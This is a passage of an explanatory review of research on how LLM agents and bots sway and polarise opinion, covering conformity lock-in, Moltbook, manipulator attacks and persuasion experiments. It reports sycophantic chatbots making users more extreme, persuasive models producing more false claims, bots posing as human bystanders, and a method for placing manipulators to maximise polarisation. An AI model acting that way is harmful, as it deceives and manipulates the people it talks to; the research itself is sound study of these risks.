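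Several assumptions make the simulated population easier to move than a real one might be. Users of the tool publish every edit, and readers take the edited post as the author's real opinion. Nobody follows or unfollows anyone, and no news arrives from outside. The researchers chose the levels of stubbornness instead of measuring them on a platform. Earlier experiments with groups of people support the Friedkin-Johnsen model in general, but this study did not test whether people change their minds after reading edited posts, so its result is a prediction that depends on these assumptions.

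### Why a group can hold a view its members would not choose

People in the Friedkin-Johnsen model always give some weight to their first opinion. An LLM agent may have no first opinion to return to. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied agents with no memory. Each experiment gave a group of agents, usually 50 and all running on the same model, two opposing opinions to choose between, such as "gun control" and "gun rights". At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent saw no arguments and was not shown its own previous answer.

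Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the results. Call the opinions A and B, and let m be the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. If everyone supports A, m is +1. If the group is evenly split, it is 0, and if everyone supports B, it is −1. The probability that an agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

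The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, so P rises from 0 to 1. β (beta) measures conformity, and when it is 0 the agent chooses at random. h measures the model's own preference, positive for A and negative for B. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others while an outside field favours one direction.

Suppose that β is 1.5 and h is 0.1, a mild preference for A. In an evenly split group,

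P(0) = ½ [tanh(0.15) + 1] ≈ 0.57

so the agent is slightly more likely to choose A. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, m is −0.8 and

P(−0.8) = ½ [tanh(−1.05) + 1] ≈ 0.11

The agents are still biased towards A. Without that bias, the probability of choosing A at this point would be 0.08 instead of 0.11. But 89 per cent of the agents that now answer will choose B, and their answers become part of the majority that the next agent sees. The group settles at about 44 of its 50 agents supporting B, where the share choosing B equals the share already supporting it. If the same group had started evenly split, about 48 agents would have ended up supporting A. The group ends up favouring B only if it starts with more than roughly 33 supporters of B.

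This kind of lock-in requires β to be above 1 and the preference h, whichever side it favours, to be smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 1.5 the limit is about 0.14, so a preference of 0.1 leaves the group vulnerable, while a preference of 0.2 would always bring it back to A. A locked group can still escape if enough agents happen to choose A in a short time, but this may take very long.

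De Marzo and colleagues call the result "collective misalignment", which means only that the group has ended up on the opposite side from the one it would reach after an even start. The term applies to a preference between pizza and pasta as much as to opinions on vaccines, and the locked-in opinion need not be false or harmful.

In one experiment, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 70 per cent of the agents started in favour of biological sex classification, some runs moved towards each option, and when 90 per cent did, virtually every run stayed with that classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the Gemma groups always ended up supporting renewables. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents given the gender question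 moved towards self-identification from every starting split.

More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the lock-in region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started the groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it recovered. The percentages are less certain than the mechanism, because rewording the prompt could move a pair into or out of the region, while the S-shaped curve appeared with all five wordings tested.

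Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was strong in only one of three families. Brockers and colleagues found instead that the most capable models changed their opinions least, but each agent in that study had an opinion written into its instructions, whereas the agents here had none. A bot with a persona and a memory has existing views to stay consistent with, so these experiments probably overstate how easily it would follow a majority.

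Some of the conformity may also be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internals of models that had switched to a majority's answer and found that some still represented their original view. When the researchers pushed Qwen models back towards that view, the models gave their original answer again. In most of these tests, the disagreeing peers followed a script and repeated one sentence word for word. Still, agents that all give the same answer may agree less than they appear to.

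### When the pressure is temporary

If a group can settle on either of two opinions, a temporary push can change its opinion even after the push ends. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never changed their answer, and later removed them. On the gender pair, the regular agents switched sides and didn't switch back after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, they returned to their original view, even though the stubborn agents had outnumbered them by more than four to one. The number of stubborn agents needed to tip a group varied widely with the model and the topic, and in some cases a small minority was enough.

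The agents respond to the majority they see, which may differ from the real one. A few very active accounts, or accounts that a ranking algorithm favours, can therefore have the influence of a much larger group. Even without anyone intending it, a group could get stuck on one opinion because of who happened to post first, and an operator who tested each agent alone would find only its usual preference. Attackers can exploit the same mechanism to move a group to one side or to split it.

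### A committed minority that argues

De Marzo's agents saw only a list of positions. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) also let agents give reasons. They ran 50 Llama 3.2 agents through ten rounds of discussion on four topics. Between 0 and 10 of the agents were biased, meaning they held the position +2 ("strongly agree") throughout but wrote a new justification each round. The neutral agents started at −1, 0 or +1, read everyone's positions and justifications, and could move by at most one point per round.

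The table shows how far the neutral agents moved on average. Since they started near 0, the largest possible average shift was about 2. The second column gives the result of a Friedkin-Johnsen model with the same numbers of biased and neutral members.

| Biased agents | Friedkin-Johnsen | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration rules | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
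| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

With ten biased agents, the neutral ones came close to the extreme position on three topics, and most of the movement happened in the first three rounds. But on the same three topics, the agents moved by 0.66 to 0.78 even with no biased agents (top row). Subtracting this drift leaves an effect of 1.1 to 1.5 for ten biased agents, which is still large. For two biased agents, it leaves 0.2 to 0.4 on three topics and a slightly negative number on climate change.

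Berjawi and colleagues attribute the drift on vaccines to a bias in the model, but they do not separate topic bias from agreement bias. Agents moved towards agreement on vaccine mandates, stricter immigration rules and climate action. Few political outlooks would produce that combination, and agreement bias would explain it more simply. Testing negated statements would help to settle the question, as would testing biased agents at −2, which Berjawi and colleagues propose as a next step.

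The researchers also conclude that discussion in words amplifies a minority's influence more than the classical model predicts. That conclusion depends on their choice of 0.5 for the classical population's stubbornness. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the Friedkin-Johnsen formula gives a shift of about 1.25 for ten biased members after ten rounds, close to the Llama results. The experiment may therefore show only that Llama 3.2 agents are very easily swayed, not that language itself adds anything. The researchers tested no other language model.

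The neutral agents' wording also grew closer to that of the biased agents, even where their positions had shifted only moderately. A moderator who read the posts would overestimate how far the group agreed. The opposite error is also possible, because many changes of belief did not show in the agents' messages in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which simulated networks of 18 to 42 agents. Researchers who want to know a network's opinion need to measure positions separately from posts, and even stated positions may hide the kind of dissent that *Silent Dissent* found.

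### Moltbook, a network without people

All these simulations put agents in conditions that favour influence. In the last two sets of experiments on majorities and minorities, for example, every agent saw every other agent's views. A less controlled test is Moltbook, a Reddit-style platform launched in January 2026. Only AI agents can post, comment and vote there, though people can watch. Owners connect their agents to it, mostly through an open-source program called OpenClaw. About every 30 minutes, an agent downloads a list of instructions from the platform and follows them, which may include checking the feed, commenting or writing a post.

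*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents had almost no lasting influence on each other. If upvotes shaped what agents write, an agent's next posts should resemble its popular posts more than its unpopular ones. Li and colleagues divided each agent's history into batches of ten posts and compared each batch with the one before. The later posts moved no closer to the popular ones than they would have if the votes had been random. Commenting on a post had no visible effect either, as the agent's next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20.

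*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion using data from the platform's first month. The researchers compared agents' posts with the persona descriptions in their profiles. For 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents they could test, posts matched the persona less well after the agent's most upvoted post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a response to social reward.

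The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because an agent can drift away from its persona without copying its own popular posts. But Li and colleagues compared their results with chance, while the before-and-after comparison in *MoltNet* has no such check. Agents' similarity to their personas was already declining over their first week, from 0.509 to 0.476. In February, a craze for minting tokens also flooded the platform, accounting for 96 per cent of all posts on one day. Either could have caused similarity to fall after an agent's most popular post, even if upvotes had no effect.

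Feng and colleagues also found that 13.7 per cent of comments were hostile when the opening post was hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent otherwise. This could be contagion, or each commenter may have reacted separately to a provocative post. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) similarly warns that reply links in its own Moltbook data show that two messages are associated, not that one caused the other.

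The agents often had little conversation through which to influence one another. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads, and 64.6 per cent of comments had no argumentative connection to the post. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. The instruction list did change behaviour. New posting limits took effect at once, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until the platform made it a step in the list. When agents obey one central file, the platform's operator may influence them much more than other agents do.

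Some patterns on Moltbook still look social. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity were distributed much as in human communities, with a few very prominent posts and many obscure ones. Such patterns can arise without any agent changing its mind. Communities also developed their own ways of writing, but *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which covers 3.1 million posts over 100 days, attributes this to agents gathering where others already wrote as they did. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise describes earlier work that links local convergence to which agents joined and which stayed.

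Moltbook therefore gives little support to the idea that agents who share a platform will inevitably pull one another towards a common view. It does not refute the conformity model, because its agents rarely faced a visible majority. About two thirds of the posts in *MoltNet* received no comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, so an agent might go along with a thread while replying to it and then start afresh half an hour later. Li and colleagues looked for changes in later posts, so their tests would miss this. People also had some influence on the platform. Feng and colleagues cite research that traced many of its viral events to them.

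### Networks that include people

The conformity experiments, the study of biased minorities and the findings from Moltbook involve only agents. Tsirtsis and colleagues used posts by real people but simulated the population that read the edited versions. None of these studies shows how far a biased bot would shift opinion in a human community.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) did involve real users, on Reddit, but tested a much simpler kind of influence. Accounts that looked human and accounts that were openly bots gave users symbolic awards. Users were told either that they had earned the award, for example with a logical argument, or that they had won it in a random draw. Awards did not make people more active or increase their impact on others, and a random award from a bot could reduce both. Awards did encourage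 users to talk to one another directly. People may be fairly resistant to simple nudges from bots, but Oda and colleagues caution that this may not extend to bots that can hold a human-like conversation.

Testing whether a small bias can shift a whole network's opinion requires people and LLM agents in the same network. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a design with 200 people in human-only networks, Grok-4-Fast agents in AI-only networks, and 100 people and 100 agents in mixed networks. If opinions spread differently in the mixed networks than in the human-only ones, the agents are the likely cause.

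## Do LLM bots polarise the people around them?

A bot can change people's opinions without polarising them, and it can polarise a population without changing its average opinion. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, use two measures that help to keep these effects apart. They score each person's opinion from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour) and calculate

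polarisation = the average of (opinion − mean opinion)²

extremity = the average distance of opinions from 0

Polarisation here means the variance of opinions, which is the square of their standard deviation. Extremity increases as people move away from neutral in either direction.

Suppose four residents hold the opinions −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on the new swimming pool. The mean is 0 and everyone is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25 and the extremity is 0.5. If all four held the opinion 0.9 instead, the variance would be 0 and the extremity 0.9.

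Now suppose the original four residents all talk to bots that run on the same model. Its topic bias favours the pool, and each resident moves halfway towards +0.8. Their opinions become 0.15, 0.15, 0.65 and 0.65. Both measures of polarisation fall, the variance from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the extremity from 0.5 to 0.4. But the average opinion rises from 0 to 0.4, and nobody opposes the pool any more. Bots that share a topic bias therefore tend to reduce measured polarisation while they move opinion, and a researcher who reported only the variance might count this as an improvement.

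Bots can raise polarisation only by pushing groups apart, for example by agreeing with each person's own view. If every resident moves 0.2 further in the direction they already lean, the opinions become −0.7, −0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The variance almost doubles, to 0.49, while the average stays at 0. Sycophancy could have this effect, but agreement bias could not, because it pulls supporters and opponents in the same direction.

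A shared bias can also polarise people if it sways only one side. If the two supporters move to 0.65 and the two opponents stay at −0.5, the variance rises to 0.33. It rises further if the opponents react against the bot. *F*** You Biden* (2026) describes such a reaction in a well-known experiment from 2018, before LLM bots existed. Bail and colleagues found that Republicans who followed a liberal bot on Twitter became more conservative.

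### Manipulators on both sides

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues simulated an attack intended to polarise a network. The users were LLM agents, mostly running on GPT-4.1-mini, and the connections between them came from real Twitter and Reddit data or from a synthetic network. Each agent had an opinion, a level of stubbornness and a level of activity, with more active agents posting more often. At each step, one agent wrote a post that reflected its opinion, and its followers read the post and reported their new opinions.

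The researchers then turned two, four or six users into manipulators. They moved each one to the extreme it already leaned towards, so a user at 0.3 went to +1 and a user at −0.3 went to −1. They also made the manipulators more active and more stubborn. In the main version, the manipulators never changed their opinions.

The most effective attack spread the manipulators across communities, groups of users with many connections to one another. It ranked communities by a score:

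priority = (1 − distance of the average opinion from 0) × number of members

A community of 40 people with an average opinion of 0.2 scores 32, while a community of 60 with an average of 0.6 scores 24. The attack therefore favours large groups that are not yet extreme. Where possible, it alternates between groups that lean for and against, and within each group it picks well-connected users who share the group's leaning. This method raised polarisation more than picking the users with the most followers.

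Even small numbers of manipulators noticeably increased polarisation, and larger numbers increased it faster and further. Manipulators who could change their minds had much less effect, because other users often drew them back from the extremes. The general pattern held with two other language models and three discussion topics, although the size of the effect varied. Some of the increase is automatic, because the variance used to measure polarisation includes the manipulators' own opinions, which are now −1 or +1.

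### Why the countermeasures fell short

The first kind of countermeasure made some users moderators. Neutral moderators always expressed an opinion of 0. Contrarian moderators always took the most extreme position on the opposite side from their neighbours, so one whose neighbours averaged +0.1 would express an opinion of −1. In highly polarised networks under attack, contrarians generally worked better than neutral moderators. Without an attack, they could increase polarisation, because they exposed fairly moderate users to extreme posts. A platform that used contrarians would need to know whether it was under attack.

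The second kind changed the network for everyone. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested five such changes:

- adding neutral posts to what users read
- showing users random posts from earlier in the simulation
- giving each user extra connections to people they did not already follow
- making readers ignore, half the time, posts by anyone whose opinion was beyond 0.5 in either direction
- making all users more active

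The last of these had a notable effect because the manipulators no longer dominated the conversation. Both kinds of countermeasure reduced the damage, but polarisation generally stayed higher than in the same network without manipulators.

A likely reason is that none of the countermeasures removed the manipulators. They kept posting from the same extreme positions, and the countermeasures only diluted their posts or blocked some of them. A real platform could suspend such accounts if it identified them. But it might notice the attack late, and the attackers could adapt. The simulation includes neither possibility.

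### How simulated users differ from people

These results depend on how LLM agents react to posts, and people react differently. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *DEBATE*. They put 2,788 people in the United States into groups of four, and each group discussed one of 107 controversial topics. Each participant talked to the other three in turn and privately rated their own opinion from 1 to 6 before and after. The researchers then created a simulated twin of each participant from the person's demographic details, starting opinion, reasons and first post, and had the twins hold the discussion.

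The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by an average of 0.10 among the people and 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B. The twins moved too readily towards their partners' views, while people with extreme opinions were more likely to keep them. One participant distrusted mainstream news because billionaires owned it and still did at the end, but the participant's twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Training the model on human discussions reduced the twins' average fall to 0.06, much closer to the human figure.

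This could distort a simulated attack in two ways. Agents that give in too easily would exaggerate the influence of six manipulators, and agents that converge too easily would make the network around those manipulators less polarised than a human one. Because these errors work in opposite directions, scaling down the results is not enough to correct them. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which also uses simulated participants, presents its findings as hypotheses to test on people, and the results on manipulators are best used the same way.

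### Ten minutes in a polarised network

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 participants each spend ten minutes alone on an imitation of X, where 30 GPT-4o-mini agents had already discussed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a polarised network, in which the agents were emotional, certain and confrontational, or to a moderate one, in which the agents admitted doubts and cooperated. They also varied whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the posts in the feed favoured the policy.

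Participants then rated the discussion on scales from 1 to 5. The last column gives the difference measured in standard deviations, with a small adjustment for sample size.

| Perceived quality of the discussion | Polarised network | Moderate network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 4.46 | 3.35 | 1.36 |
| Emotionality | 3.58 | 2.44 | 1.53 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 2.07 | 2.90 | −1.26 |
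| Focus on group identity | 3.00 | 2.59 | 0.73 |
| Bias | 3.51 | 2.92 | 0.69 |

These differences are large, but they mostly confirm that participants noticed what the researchers showed them. Rating a thread as hostile does not mean that the reader has become more hostile. Participants in the polarised network did write fewer comments (0.28 on average, compared with 0.77), so a polarised discussion may discourage some people from joining in. Donkers and Ziegler note that most of their participants had moderate views, and that people who seek out heated arguments might react differently.

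Neither the polarised network nor the slant of the feed had a statistically significant effect on opinions about basic income. The biggest average shift was −0.41 on the five-point scale, among people who saw a polarised network with mostly opposing posts. In the other five groups, the average shift was between −0.02 and −0.10.

However, an average shift is a poor test for polarisation, because the changes would cancel out if supporters became more supportive and opponents more opposed. In the published figures, individual shifts varied more in the polarised network than in the moderate one for all three kinds of feed, which may be a sign of this pattern. With a balanced feed, for example, the standard deviation was 0.55 in the polarised network and 0.43 in the moderate one. Each group had only about 20 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and it does not show that the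 two sides moved apart.

The experiment also had no group that stayed off the platform, so it compared a polarised discussion only with a moderate one. The agents wrote nothing new while participants were there, so no participant received a reply. The experiment therefore tested the effect of reading bots' arguments, not of arguing with a bot.

### Awards from bots on Reddit

Oda and colleagues' Reddit experiment with symbolic awards took place on a real platform, but it tested an even weaker form of contact. The researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments from 12 general-interest communities between April 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned each to one of eight kinds of award or to a control group without an award, with 263 to 275 posts and comments in each group. The eight kinds combined two types of account (apparently human or openly a bot) with four reasons for the award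 (logic, empathy, moral integrity or a lottery win).

The study mainly measured how much users wrote in the next 12 hours, compared with the week before, and how others responded. Activity dropped slightly among people who won a bot's lottery. Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen winner would show a more favourable change in activity than a randomly chosen control user about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the award had no effect.

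Even this result is uncertain. Making many comparisons increases the chance of a false positive. The researchers had planned to correct for this, but reported uncorrected figures after finding mostly null effects. They also excluded political communities and never measured opinions. The experiment therefore suggests that a friendly message from a bot does little to change how active people are, but it cannot show whether a bot that argues about politics would polarise them.

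### People and agents in one network

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* addresses the question more directly. Its networks were grids of 25 positions, each holding a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. The researchers scored statements as −1, 0 or +1 and calculated the variance of the scores.

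The final variance was 0.45 with only people, 0.36 on average with only Grok agents, and 0.20 with equal numbers of both. The mixed network was therefore the least polarised, but no statements against the claim remained in it, only supportive and neutral ones. As in the swimming pool example, variance can fall because one side has disappeared.

The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the difference between them may be due to chance. They asked everyone to write what the group would accept, which encourages agreement. The participants also changed every round, so the experiment tracked statements rather than anyone's beliefs. In the networks made up only of agents, the final variance was 0.57 when the researchers asked Grok for its own opinion, compared with 0.36 when they asked for the group's. An operator's prompt can therefore affect polarisation even if it doesn't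 mention the topic.

### Bots that agree with everyone

The best evidence that chatbots can make people more extreme comes from private conversations. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Chatbots that agreed with users made their attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. If this happens to people on both sides of an issue, the population becomes more polarised. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers warn that people's preference for sycophantic chatbots may create "echo chambers".

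Something similar may have happened in public discussion. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. It measured political slant by matching words and phrases to the speeches of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average change would move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30 per cent of that side.

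Wang and colleagues trace this to comments that people had probably written with the help of an LLM. These comments tended to echo the post they answered, which moderated disagreement between opponents but reinforced the shared view between allies, and the reinforcing effect was much stronger. The increase in polarisation was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the clearest signs of LLM use.

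Hostility, however, fell. The average drop in toxicity was enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile of toxicity. Comments that people appeared to have written themselves also became more civil. Opinions in the forum therefore seem to have moved apart while affective polarisation, at least as expressed in language, declined.

This observational study examined people who used an AI tool, not bots. The researchers could only estimate which comments involved an LLM from signs such as length and how predictable the wording was. They tested whether the 2022 midterm elections or wider trends on Reddit could explain the results and concluded that neither was likely to. The slant measure may also be a weakness, because an LLM may replace everyday language with phrases that politicians use. This could make a comment look more partisan even if its author's opinion had not changed.

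### A bot that adds missing arguments

Bots can also improve a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on a bot called ArgumentBot, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and introduced it with "Have you considered".

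The researchers then counted the different arguments in the participants' own messages, leaving out the bot's. In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 arguments, compared with 14.7 for groups without it. In the second, groups averaged 15.4 without the bot, 17.4 when it appeared as a moderator, and 16.6 when it appeared as an AI moderator. The overall effect per person was 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second.

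Disclosing that the moderator was an AI made no statistically significant difference. The bot's role seemed to matter more. When it posed as an ordinary participant, it increased the number of arguments per person in the first experiment but had no measurable effect in the second.

In the second experiment, however, people in most of the groups with a bot felt that the discussion represented their own and others' views less well, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. They also felt that people had less opportunity to contribute, although the bot did not change how evenly people contributed. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot may have distracted people by introducing arguments regardless of whether they fitted the conversation. The list also left out fringe opinions, which may have made people who held them feel ignored.

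The experiments did not measure polarisation, and a wider range of arguments does not necessarily mean less of it. Participants may simply have repeated some of the additional arguments from the bot. AI in healthcare is also a fairly open question, and people might be less receptive on a topic such as abortion.

### A bot that corrects beliefs

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bot could make beliefs more accurate. Around the 2024 US presidential election, they asked 1,265 people to rate, on a five-point scale, their belief in true and false statements about immigration, inflation, fuel and overpopulation. Participants then saw three responses and could change their ratings. In the control group, all three came from other people. In the treatment group, one came from a bot based on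 GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers told the bot whether the statement was true and gave it access to more than 70,000 news articles. The bot predicted each person's preferred news sources and style of argument, then adapted its message to them. Beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it, a difference of about half a standard deviation of the individual changes.

Participants also chose whom to follow in later rounds, and 70 per cent of those in the treatment group followed the bot at least once. Even with the bot excluded, the people they followed also held more accurate beliefs, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group. Some of this gap may be because everyone in the treatment group had a bot and so held more accurate beliefs on average. But the gap is bigger than the bot's average effect on beliefs, so participants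 probably also chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs.

The bot in this experiment resembles the biased bots that pull everybody towards the same opinion, except that the opinion it promoted was correct. Proma and colleagues warn that somebody could use a similar bot to spread misinformation. They did not test such a bot, and people may resist false claims more than true ones, but their bot's method of tailoring messages did not require the messages to be true.

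### Bots designed to reduce hostility

Other researchers have tried to reduce polarisation directly. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which people talked to GPT-4o for six minutes about US support for Ukraine. When it was instructed to encourage moderate views, polarisation of opinion fell, and a weaker effect remained a month later. But it appeared only in some participants, and the effect on affective polarisation was modest.

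Two other studies gave the chatbot a partisan identity. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had people talk to a bot that represented the other party, on the theory that even an accurate portrayal would contradict exaggerated stereotypes. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) paired participants with a chatbot from their own party or the other one, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Both studies report the reductions named in their titles. In the second, some people did not notice that the chatbot disagreed with them, perhaps because it was so respectful.

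Talking to an LLM does not necessarily reduce polarisation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 conversations about political issues, averaging ten minutes each. The conversations changed people's attitudes, but there was no evidence that they narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue with one another, did narrow it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests one possible obstacle. Among its 336 participants, moderates seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views could become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This observation comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, not a test of the effect.

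Volunteers in an experiment may also be more willing to listen than the people whose hostility causes problems. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, tried to reach hostile people on Reddit with a program that detected personal insults and automatically posted a calming reply. In their randomised trial, such replies could reduce how often people insulted others. Replies that expressed appreciation worked best, and some other approaches did not work. The researchers had written all 35 replies in advance, so the bot did not use an LLM. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers offered conversations with LLM chatbots to people whose toxic comments moderators had removed from seven large Reddit communities. Many of the conversations were short or superficial, and 21 per cent included some hostility.

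### Tailoring the style or the conclusion

Helpful and harmful bots can both personalise their messages. Proma and colleagues' bot adapted its sources and style to each person but gave everyone the same conclusion about a statement. A sycophantic chatbot adapts the conclusion to the user, as do manipulators who push each community further in the direction it already leans. An operator who wants to avoid polarising people could therefore test whether a bot gives the same substantive answer to users on opposite sides.

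Drawing everyone towards the same conclusion is only an improvement if the conclusion is justified. Proma and colleagues chose statements that they could check and told the bot the right answer. A bot with an unnoticed topic bias also draws everyone towards one conclusion, but nobody has checked it, and a question such as whether to build a swimming pool may have no right answer. A bot that encourages moderation also steers people towards a particular position. On some issues that position is wrong, and moving everyone towards it would reduce polarisation but make people's beliefs less accurate.

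ArgumentBot avoids much of this problem because it adds considerations without arguing for a conclusion. Whoever chooses the arguments on its list still has some power over the discussion. A town could publish the list and let residents object to it, which would be much harder with a leaning hidden in a model's training.

A bot can also deceive people while having a good effect on them. Hemphill and colleagues posted their calming replies from accounts with ordinary usernames, and team members wrote other comments by hand to give those accounts a history. People who received a reply could reasonably have thought that a bystander objected to the insult. The purpose was benign, but the bots used the same kind of false identity that a manipulator would use.

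## How far can a bot change what people believe?

A bot can change someone's opinion only if that person reads what it writes and accepts at least part of it. Many experiments pay people to talk to the bot, which guarantees that they read its messages. Field experiments study people in more ordinary use, without that guarantee, so their averages can include people who never saw the bot's arguments. The two methods can give very different results, even on the same topic with participants from the same pool.

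### Paid conversations about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a language model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

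The conversations moved participants' opinions towards the model's side by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with it. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift.

To find out what made the chatbots persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions.

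| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most promising reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably came from post-training. The reply-picking model was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build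 a persuasive bot and avoid the leading developers' safeguards.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than seven alternative instructions did. Two techniques from political campaigning, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing on the listener's experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, so this does not prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion. However, the reply-picking model also increased both claims and persuasion in the open-weight models, which fits that explanation.

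When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Another model, whose fact-checks agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told one Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model that makes very many claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material.

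Combining the most effective settings would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who start out opposed. With those settings, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

### Candidates, debates and petitions

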